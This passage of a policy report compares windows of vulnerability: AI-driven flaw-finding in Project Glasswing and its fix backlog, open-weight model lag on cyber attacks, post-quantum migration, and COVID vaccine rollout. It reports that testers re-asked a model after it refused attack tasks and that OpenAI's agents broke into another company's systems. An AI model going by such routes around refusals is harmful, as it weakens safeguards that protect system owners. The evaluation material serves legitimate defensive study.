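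Anthropic then added 150 organisations to the project, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage. In August it offered its newer Mythos 5 model through security firms, along with $35 million in credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its public models still block most cyber work, including some that would help defenders.

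### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Much of the world's software relies on open-source components, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. When Anthropic finds a flaw in one of them, someone else usually has to fix it. Claude first lists candidates, or suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. If the maintainers agree, they write and release a fix, which users must then install. Some maintainers ask for the candidates before an outside firm has checked them.

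By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 candidate flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were also serious. Anthropic estimated that the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that reviewers would confirm the rest of the 6,202 at the same rate. That estimate would be too high if reviewers had started with the most convincing candidates.

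Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including 175 that only Claude had rated. The 75 fixes released by then equalled 14 percent of those reports, but only about 1 percent of the serious flaws that Claude suspected. The 1 percent figure is a poor measure of the maintainers' response, because they had not yet heard of most of the suspected flaws.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers still had most of the usual 90 days before Anthropic would publish the details, and some release fixes without announcing them. Others were already overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that had not yet been fixed.

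Figures covering all severity levels show progress after May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early totals for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates listed by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
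| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week between the two dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an outside check, and some of those will be wrong. But it could grow, because the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Maintainers have released 629 fixes, but Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed them.

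Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, takes a much harsher view of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 fixes on the same date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws while the ledger added 15. Anthropic's published definitions do not explain why the two counts differ.

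VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6 percent, but this counts thousands of unreviewed candidates as known flaws awaiting repair. Dividing by the 5,087 reports would give about 4 percent, or 12 percent with the dashboard's count of fixes. All three figures are low, but the highest is about twenty times the lowest.

VulnCheck also takes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic delays its reports. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for one of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates are better evidence of poor record-keeping than of rediscovery. Garrity's September analysis has stronger evidence of delay, since developers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

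Many of the findings also matter less than the early announcements suggested. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or did not intend to fix. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Poireault. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, curl found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Curl may not be typical, but every false report takes time from people who could be writing fixes.

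Anthropic changed its methods because it had too few reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a free scanner in October, when the company had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Projects that sign up can request scans and sort the results themselves, which shortens Anthropic's queue but may lengthen their own.

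Organisations repair flaws much faster when they scan their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Businesses could change their own code immediately, while open-source repairs had to go through outside reviewers and volunteers.

Delay is also becoming riskier because several AI models may find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the likelihood of rediscovery prompted the change.

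The new deadlines apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Maintainers get another 30 days to fix serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, after which Anthropic will start publishing those that remain unfixed. The company will negotiate longer periods for some critical infrastructure. A short deadline helps users if it leads to a faster repair, or if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. If the maintainers are overwhelmed, publishing the flaw exposes it to attackers before a fix exists.

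### How long the head start lasts

The backlog would matter less if attackers had to wait years for a model like Mythos Preview. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the wait. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares new open-weight models with older closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. If an open-weight model released in June performs as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

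AISI first used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were suitable for people with technical training but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

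The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. One test required 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it came out.

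AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had indicated a lag of six to ten months. Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models' safeguards hardly interfered, and when DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

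The estimate has several weaknesses. AISI tested only two recent open-weight models and made little effort to maximise their performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It used few simulated networks, and none had human defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. The closed models in the comparison also date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest improvements AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make similar gains.

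If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one comparable to the model in Project Glasswing would appear roughly between early August and early November 2026, counting from the project's start on 7 April. The older range of six to ten months would put it between early October 2026 and early February 2027. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the usual lag as about eight months, which would mean early December. On most of these estimates, defenders had little or no time left in November, when Anthropic counted 4,458 reported flaws without a fix.

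Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months fits both of AISI's ranges. GLM-5.3 came out in August, at the early end of the forecast. Its successes against Firefox show that within seven months of Glasswing's launch, anyone could download a model capable of breaking into a major browser. They do not prove that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because Anthropic used a different set-up in its experiments with Firefox.

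Some attackers may not have had to wait for an open-weight model. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a state such as China could develop similar abilities itself, or train a model on the outputs of an American one. Criminals without such resources would usually get the capability later, so fixing flaws would still help defenders somewhat, even after the most capable attackers had caught up.

### The "defenders' window" letter

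OpenAI had also been limiting its strongest cyber abilities to approved defenders. Its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender’s Window* that defenders had a short time to act before capable open-weight models spread. He wrote it in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

Brockman describes asking a public OpenAI model to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including settings that would have let someone forge emails from his address. It then spent about an hour fixing them. Many of the problems were probably harmless on their own, and a small website is far easier to change than a hospital network. Still, several came from how the site was set up, which its software suppliers could not have corrected for him.

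In late August OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which more than 150 organisations supported. The letter urges every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency that takes priority over everything except critical operations. It asks owners who cannot update a system without disrupting an essential service to protect it in other ways and check that the protection works. It also asks security companies to help the operators of critical infrastructure install AI tools, and to measure success partly by how many organisations they have protected. It calls on governments to pay for defences at services that lack staff or money, and on AI companies to provide models, funding and training.

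The signatories promised very little that anyone could check later. The letter contains no deadlines, spending commitments or coverage targets, so an organisation could sign it without changing anything.

OpenAI made a more specific commitment a few days later. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) offers $1 billion in subsidised access to OpenAI's models, with training and technical help, mainly for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. About 2,000 organisations and teams already had access to the company's restricted tools. OpenAI also began a trial with a group that shares security information among American public bodies, to train staff and help them sort findings and coordinate repairs.

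OpenAI hopes that defenders will use the $1 billion within six months, by about March 2027. Much of it covers use of OpenAI's own products, so the figure is a poor guide to how many systems will become safer. The training may matter more for a small water utility, which may have nobody who can judge whether a suggested change would interrupt the water supply.

### Criticism and the case for wider access

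In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, written in June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing a fantastic public relations move. He complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected the public to trust figures it could not examine. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

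His complaint about repairs was accurate, and the November figures only partly address it. Anthropic had reason to withhold details, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. As a compromise, its ledger lists a code for each finding, computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can check it against the code to confirm that Anthropic has not changed it since publishing the code. A match does not show that the flaw is serious, and the unexplained gap between 217 and 629 fixes gives outsiders another reason for caution.

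Schneier's claim about the model itself is harder to support. AISI's tests showed a large improvement in April, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks. But GPT-5.5 made a similar jump the same month, so Anthropic was not alone in the lead for long. And the tests measure skill at attacking, which is related to, but not the same as, finding new flaws in real software.

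VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and found evidence of attacks on only two. Garrity sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But there would also be few attacks if the programme had fixed the flaws before attackers found them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether attackers tend to exploit similar flaws when nobody fixes them early. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

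Another criticism, from Ee and Kraprayoon, is that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies, while many hospitals, utilities and ports had no access. There was a good argument for starting with large suppliers. A repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect far more people than a repair by one hospital, and an AI company can supervise 50 users of a dangerous model more easily than 50,000. But suppliers cannot fix a hospital's passwords or settings, or rewrite programs the hospital commissioned for itself.

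Ee and Kraprayoon favour differential access, their term for shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. A company might promote a weak tool to everybody, offer a stronger one to vetted users, and let only a few organisations use the most dangerous. Besides restricting access, somebody has to make sure that defenders can use what they receive. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restrictions delay useful products, make it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims, and divide organisations into those with access and those without.

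Giving everyone the strongest models at once would end the defenders' head start. It could also make the backlog worse, since more people would send reports to the same maintainers. Evidence from Glasswing suggests that wider access helps most when it reaches organisations that can repair their own systems, as Mozilla and the business customers did.

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with the defenders of energy, water, transport and communications, and of shared software on which many sectors depend. They would also work through cloud companies and firms that manage security for others, because each already serves many customers. Developers would then have to adapt a general model into tools for particular workplaces. A hospital cannot risk an automatic change that switches off a monitor, so engineers might first test the tool on a detailed simulation of the hospital's network. An American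 government programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and fix security flaws in hospital systems.

Small organisations would also need people to install and supervise the tools, but most cannot match the salaries that banks pay. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore propose sending engineers to work inside these organisations, perhaps through a national service scheme. Security companies have little reason to design products for such a small and varied market. Governments could give them a reason by promising to buy tools for government networks if the tools meet a set standard.

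## Quantum-resistant encryption: data stolen now and read later

Project Glasswing gave defenders a few months' head start, while cryptographers have had more than thirty years' warning about quantum computers. These machines use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer break the public-key encryption used across the internet. Nobody has yet built a machine large enough to run it on real keys. But a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists, so the window of vulnerability is already open for secrets that will still matter then.

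### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely. Each has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key mathematically linked to it. In RSA, one of the main systems, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 is harder. RSA-2048 uses products 617 digits long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find their factors in a reasonable time. Shor's method, run on a large enough quantum computer, would find them. It would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem and uses much shorter keys.

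These systems are used for key establishment and digital signatures. In key establishment, a browser connecting to a bank exchanges public messages with it, from which each computes the same secret key. They then use that key to encrypt the session with a faster cipher such as AES. A quantum computer would weaken AES without breaking it, and longer AES keys would make up for the loss. A digital signature shows that a website belongs to the bank, or that an update came from a phone's maker.

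A spy who records the connection gets the public messages as well as the encrypted text. With a quantum computer, the spy could work out a private key from those messages, recompute the session key and read everything. Changing the bank's encryption before then would not protect the copy the spy already has. Security specialists call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gives it as a reason for replacing vulnerable encryption. Copying leaves little trace, so outsiders cannot tell how much encrypted traffic governments have stored.

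The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where the point nearest to a given position is hard to find. SLH-DSA uses hash functions, which scramble data in ways nobody knows how to reverse.

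### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations must replace vulnerable systems before the machine exists, and sooner still if they hold long-term secrets. The rule that bears Mosca's name, set out in Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, uses three lengths of time:

- *X* is the number of years the data must stay secret.
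- *Y* is the number of years the organisation needs to migrate to new encryption.
- *Z* is the number of years until a large enough quantum computer arrives.

The organisation sends its last vulnerable message *Y* years from now, when the migration ends. That message must stay secret for another *X* years. If the machine arrives first, anyone who kept a copy can read the message while it still matters. Data is therefore at risk if:

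*X* + *Y* > *Z*

The same numbers give the length of the window. A message sent *Z* − *X* years from now stops being sensitive just as the machine arrives, and any vulnerable message sent later is at risk. The threat date for an attacker who stores data is therefore *Z* − *X*. The protection date is *Y*, so the window lasts *Y* − (*Z* − *X*), or *X* + *Y* − *Z*, years.

Suppose the machine arrives at the end of 2036, ten years from now. A shop must keep its customers' orders confidential for two years and needs five years to migrate. That adds up to seven years, so the shop is safe with three years to spare. It sends its last vulnerable message at the end of 2031, and that message no longer needs to be confidential after the end of 2033.

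If quantum computers can break today's encryption ten years from now, a hospital whose records must stay secret for 25 years, and which needs six years to migrate, is already too late to protect them all. The secrecy and migration periods total 31 years, which exceeds ten by 21. Anything the hospital sends in the 21 years from the end of 2011 to the end of 2032 is at risk if somebody records it. Migrating overnight would protect future records but not those from the past 15 years. If the records needed only eight years of secrecy, the danger would begin at the end of 2028, and the hospital could avoid it entirely by migrating in two years instead of six.

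The inequality leaves out the machine time an attacker needs to break each key. A machine that takes five days per RSA key could break about 73 a year, and one that takes an hour per elliptic-curve key could break about 8,800. Modern web connections normally create a fresh key each time, so an attacker would need a separate run for each recording. The owners of the first machines would probably start with the traffic of diplomats and weapons designers, and might never find most shoppers' old traffic worth decrypting. But many older systems used the same RSA key for years, and breaking that key would let an attacker read every recording of the traffic it protected.

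### Why forged signatures follow a different clock

An attacker cannot use a stored recording to forge a signature retroactively. To impersonate a bank, the attacker must have the machine while browsers still accept the bank's old type of signature. The secrecy period *X* therefore does not matter, and the danger exists only if *Y* > *Z*. The hospital that was too late to protect its records would still finish replacing its signatures in 2032, four years before the machine arrived.

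For signatures, however, the migration ends only when the last device stops accepting the old kind. Consider a car built in 2030 that checks software updates with a permanent elliptic-curve key. If the car stays on the road until 2045 and a quantum computer able to break the key arrives at the end of 2036, an attacker could send it forged updates for about eight years. Manufacturers therefore have to choose a device's signature scheme years before any forgery is possible. A forger could also sign a false contract and date it 2026. Archivists can protect genuine documents against this by adding quantum-resistant signatures before such a computer exists.

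Cryptocurrencies are unusually exposed because anyone who can produce a valid signature can spend a coin, and no bank can reverse the theft. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that up to 2.3 million bitcoins, more than a tenth of the supply, are both dormant and vulnerable. Many of their owners have died or lost their private keys, so nobody can move the coins to a safer kind of address. Those coins will remain vulnerable indefinitely unless the Bitcoin community changes its rules.

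Owners of active coins can protect them in the meantime by using addresses that hide the public key until the owner spends from them, and by never reusing an address. An attacker then has very little time to break the key. This protection would be enough against slow quantum computers, such as those that use individual atoms as components. But Babbush and colleagues expect faster designs, based on superconducting circuits, to break a key in the few minutes between when the owner sends a payment and when the network records it.

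### How large the machine must be

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. Errors in physical qubits are so frequent that engineers have to combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Running Shor's method on RSA-2048 takes billions of logical operations, while a machine without error correction can perform only thousands.

For years, planners used the estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the number of qubits by a factor of twenty without assuming better hardware. The new design uses approximate values, which need fewer logical qubits, and packs idle logical qubits more tightly. An active logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits, while an idle one takes 430. At the peak, 1,280 logical qubits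 are idle, so tighter packing alone saves about 1.2 million physical qubits. Each attempt takes about 12 hours and the attacker needs about nine attempts, so the attack takes roughly five days, including an allowance for errors.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again under the same physical assumptions. Later estimates are much lower because they change those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) connects each qubit to eight others, instead of the four in Gidney's grid. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use a kind of qubit that naturally resists one of the two main types of error. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which builds such qubits.

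| Published | Key attacked | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| May 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Square grid |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Square grid |
| September 2026 | RSA-2048 | 120,820 | Up to a month | Eight connections per qubit |
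| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

The estimate in the last row assumes qubits that go about 100 years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If they go only an hour without it, the estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits. Another design needs as few as 10,000 atoms, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), but atom-based machines run slowly. The fall from 20 million to 22,593 therefore overstates how much closer a working machine is. The fall to one million is firmer evidence of progress, because the assumed hardware stayed the same.

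The March 2026 estimate by Babbush and colleagues matters more for most current web traffic, which relies on elliptic curves. They withheld the details of their attack and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning how to reproduce the result. The secrecy may have gained defenders very little time, because an independent design requiring comparable resources appeared openly in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

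### Deadlines and coverage

Until June 2026, US policy directed federal agencies to prepare but set no enforceable deadline, according to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*. An executive order that month requires agencies to convert their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, SecurityWeek reports. Putting key establishment first makes sense because only stored secrets are at risk before a quantum computer can break current encryption.

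On 27 October 2026, NIST published its final timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which covers all the vulnerable algorithms. NIST will deprecate them (discourage their use) after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so choosing longer keys gains no time.

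The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has asked organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, move the most important to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031 and finish by 2035. Google's target for itself is 2029. Ivezic's *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. NIST (2026) urged organisations on 3 December to "aggressively accelerate" their plans because of rapid advances in AI and quantum computing.

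Most of these dates bind only governments, but The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) predicts that they will affect private companies too, because governments buy so much from them. Meeting a deadline doesn't guarantee secrecy. If an agency converts at the end of 2030 but has secrets it must keep for 25 years, it is safe only if nobody builds a quantum computer that can break the old encryption before the end of 2055.

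Coverage varies greatly between uses, and web traffic has moved fastest. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the traffic from human visitors to its network used post-quantum key establishment. A few browser makers and network companies had switched their users over through automatic updates. The figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, and data may travel on to the website's own server under older encryption.

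Practically no web certificates, the signed files that prove a site's identity, were post-quantum at that time, because no publicly trusted authority issued such certificates. Size is a large part of the problem. According to Regenscheid (2026), in a presentation for NIST, an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, against 384 for RSA-3072, and its public key takes 1,312 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve key. A web connection typically carries about five signatures and two public keys, which would total nearly 15 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44.

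Long-lived devices are harder to count because many sit in factories, vehicles or walls and never report which algorithms they use. Regenscheid warns that the larger signatures may cause serious difficulty for GPS and vehicle-to-vehicle radio, which can carry little data. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* that many businesses have not prepared and that some experts now talk about limiting the damage.

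### HAWK and the danger of a flawed replacement

Converting every system would not help if the new encryption turned out to be weak. A flaw that an ordinary computer could exploit would be worse than the original problem, because attackers would not have to wait for a quantum computer. Defenders would also have to migrate again. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* notes that a broken cryptographic system, unlike a bug in a program, cannot be fixed quickly unless a replacement is ready, and replacements usually take years to develop.

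NIST tries to catch such flaws by publishing candidates and inviting researchers to attack them. HAWK, a signature scheme, had survived two rounds of this review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

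HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising a disguised lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. Longer keys would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, which came from its small size.

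HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). No products used it, so nobody had to replace anything. The attack does not work on the standards NIST has already published, and in December NIST said it remained confident in them despite more recent results from Anthropic.

Like HAWK, the earlier candidate SIKE failed late. In 2022, an attack broke it in about an hour on a single computer. These failures show that public review works, but also that experts can miss a serious weakness for years. AI could make review faster and more thorough before a scheme goes into use, but it could also find a flaw in a scheme that billions of devices already rely on. NIST has reduced the risk by choosing schemes based on different kinds of mathematics. In March 2025 it selected HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

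### Hybrids and the ability to swap algorithms

A hybrid scheme uses old and new encryption together. The browser and the bank establish one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine the two into a single session key. An attacker must break both to read the session. If ML-KEM proved as weak as SIKE, the elliptic curve would still keep out anyone without a quantum computer. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in a hybrid scheme on real web connections in 2019, so the attack that later broke SIKE did not by itself expose that traffic.

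On the web, the usual version of ML-KEM adds a modest amount of data to each new connection, about 2.3 kilobytes. Hybrids also give programmers more code to get right and require another migration later to remove the elliptic-curve half. Their extra protection ends once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, because the session is then only as safe as ML-KEM. Ivezic reports that NIST's final timetable confirms a way for makers of hybrid products to get official security validation, which should remove one obstacle for government suppliers.

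Hybrid signatures are more awkward. The recipient must require both signatures, since an attacker could otherwise forge the weaker one and leave out the other. Devices that can check only the old kind would get no extra protection.

Organisations can also prepare for an unexpected break by making algorithms easy to replace. NIST calls this crypto agility and defines it as the ability to change algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure without losing security or interrupting operations. It requires spare memory and processing power in devices, a secure way to update them, and an inventory of where the organisation uses cryptography. Manufacturers have to pay for the spare capacity when they build the devices, without knowing whether anyone will need it.

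Supporting several algorithms also means that an attacker can trick both sides into using the weakest one they share. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan in which 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains still accepted deliberately weakened "export grade" keys, a remnant of American export rules from the 1990s. The team that ran the scan had found Logjam, an attack that could force connections to use those keys. Organisations therefore benefit from agility only if they also switch off the old options.

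### Whether uncertain timelines justify waiting

Sceptics can point to a long record of uncertain forecasts. In April 2015 Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key system by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. As 2026 ends, no such machine is publicly known, which is the outcome Mosca considered most likely. But an organisation that rushed to migrate in 2015 would have had no finished standards to adopt and might have chosen a scheme that researchers later broke.

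Migrating quickly still has drawbacks. Anthropic reports that Claude has found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and new code written in a hurry will probably contain more. Organisations also need the specialists who could carry out a migration to deal with the large number of software flaws described earlier. An unnecessary early migration wastes money and attention that could have reduced more immediate risks.

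Gidney argues that security should not depend on slow progress in quantum computing. The 2025 paper supports deprecating vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035, even though Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030. An organisation can recover from most of the costs of migrating too early, but it cannot make exposed data secret again if it migrates too late.

The uncertainty matters more for some data than for others. A medical record sent in 2030 that must stay secret for 25 years is at risk whether the machine arrives in 2035 or 2050. For a shop order that stays sensitive for two years, protection is urgent if the machine arrives in 2035 but not if it arrives in 2050. The case for speed is therefore strongest for long-term secrets, which hybrids can protect with little overhead, and for devices that will leave the factory with signature keys nobody can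 change. It is much weaker for web certificates, because they expire within months and issuers can replace them quickly once the new formats work, provided that browsers stop accepting the old ones before the machine arrives.

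## Pandemics: vaccines that come after the first wave

Vaccine developers can study a new virus's relatives and keep factories ready, but they cannot design the final vaccine until somebody has read the virus's genetic sequence. By then people are usually catching it, so the window of vulnerability has usually opened before work on the final vaccine begins. Organisations, by contrast, can replace vulnerable encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer large enough to break it. Nobody can hold back a natural virus while defenders prepare, so there is no equivalent of the adaptation buffer that Toner described for AI.

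### From a finished design to a vaccinated population

The American company Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's genetic sequence, according to Gigafact. The vaccine uses messenger RNA, genetic instructions from which the body's cells make a harmless piece of the virus, so Moderna did not have to produce weakened viruses or proteins first. US government scientists also helped by developing the stabilised viral protein that the instructions describe, 2 Minute Medicine reports.

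The later stages took far longer. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a trial to 8 December 2020. The start date of the large trial and the worldwide totals below come from the Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2023).

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---:|
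| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna finalises its design | 2 |
| 7 February 2020 | Moderna completes its first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech begin their large final trial | 198 |
| 8 December 2020 | First dose outside a trial | 332 |
| 31 January 2021 | 100 million doses given worldwide | 386 |
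| 24 April 2021 | One billion doses given worldwide | 469 |

Testing the COVID-19 vaccines took up most of 2020. A final-stage trial compares illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated participants, so researchers have to wait until enough of them fall ill. Designing its vaccine instantly would have saved Moderna only two days out of 332.

After regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, health services still had to give them to people. The United States aimed to give 20 million people a first dose by the end of 2020 but fell short, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID19 Developments in 2020*. In January 2021, state and local health departments were short of staff and money, and some doses went unused or were thrown away while hospital admissions broke records, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID-19 Vaccine Developments in 2021*.

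Poorer countries had trouble getting doses. COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines between countries, aimed to cover 20 percent of each country's population by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) aimed for 40 percent. More than 40 countries missed the 20 percent target and more than 90 missed the 40 percent target, according to Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*. The Serum Institute of India stopped supplying COVAX in May 2021. By contrast, Britain, Israel and Singapore vaccinated enough people during 2021 to start lifting restrictions. India had low coverage when the more dangerous delta variant arrived, and many people died.

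CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reports that vaccination still saved an estimated 19.8 million lives in its first year, and that meeting the 40 percent target everywhere would have saved about 600,000 more. The gain would have been proportionally larger in low-income countries, where Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the target would have more than doubled the number of deaths vaccines prevented.

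### The herd immunity threshold

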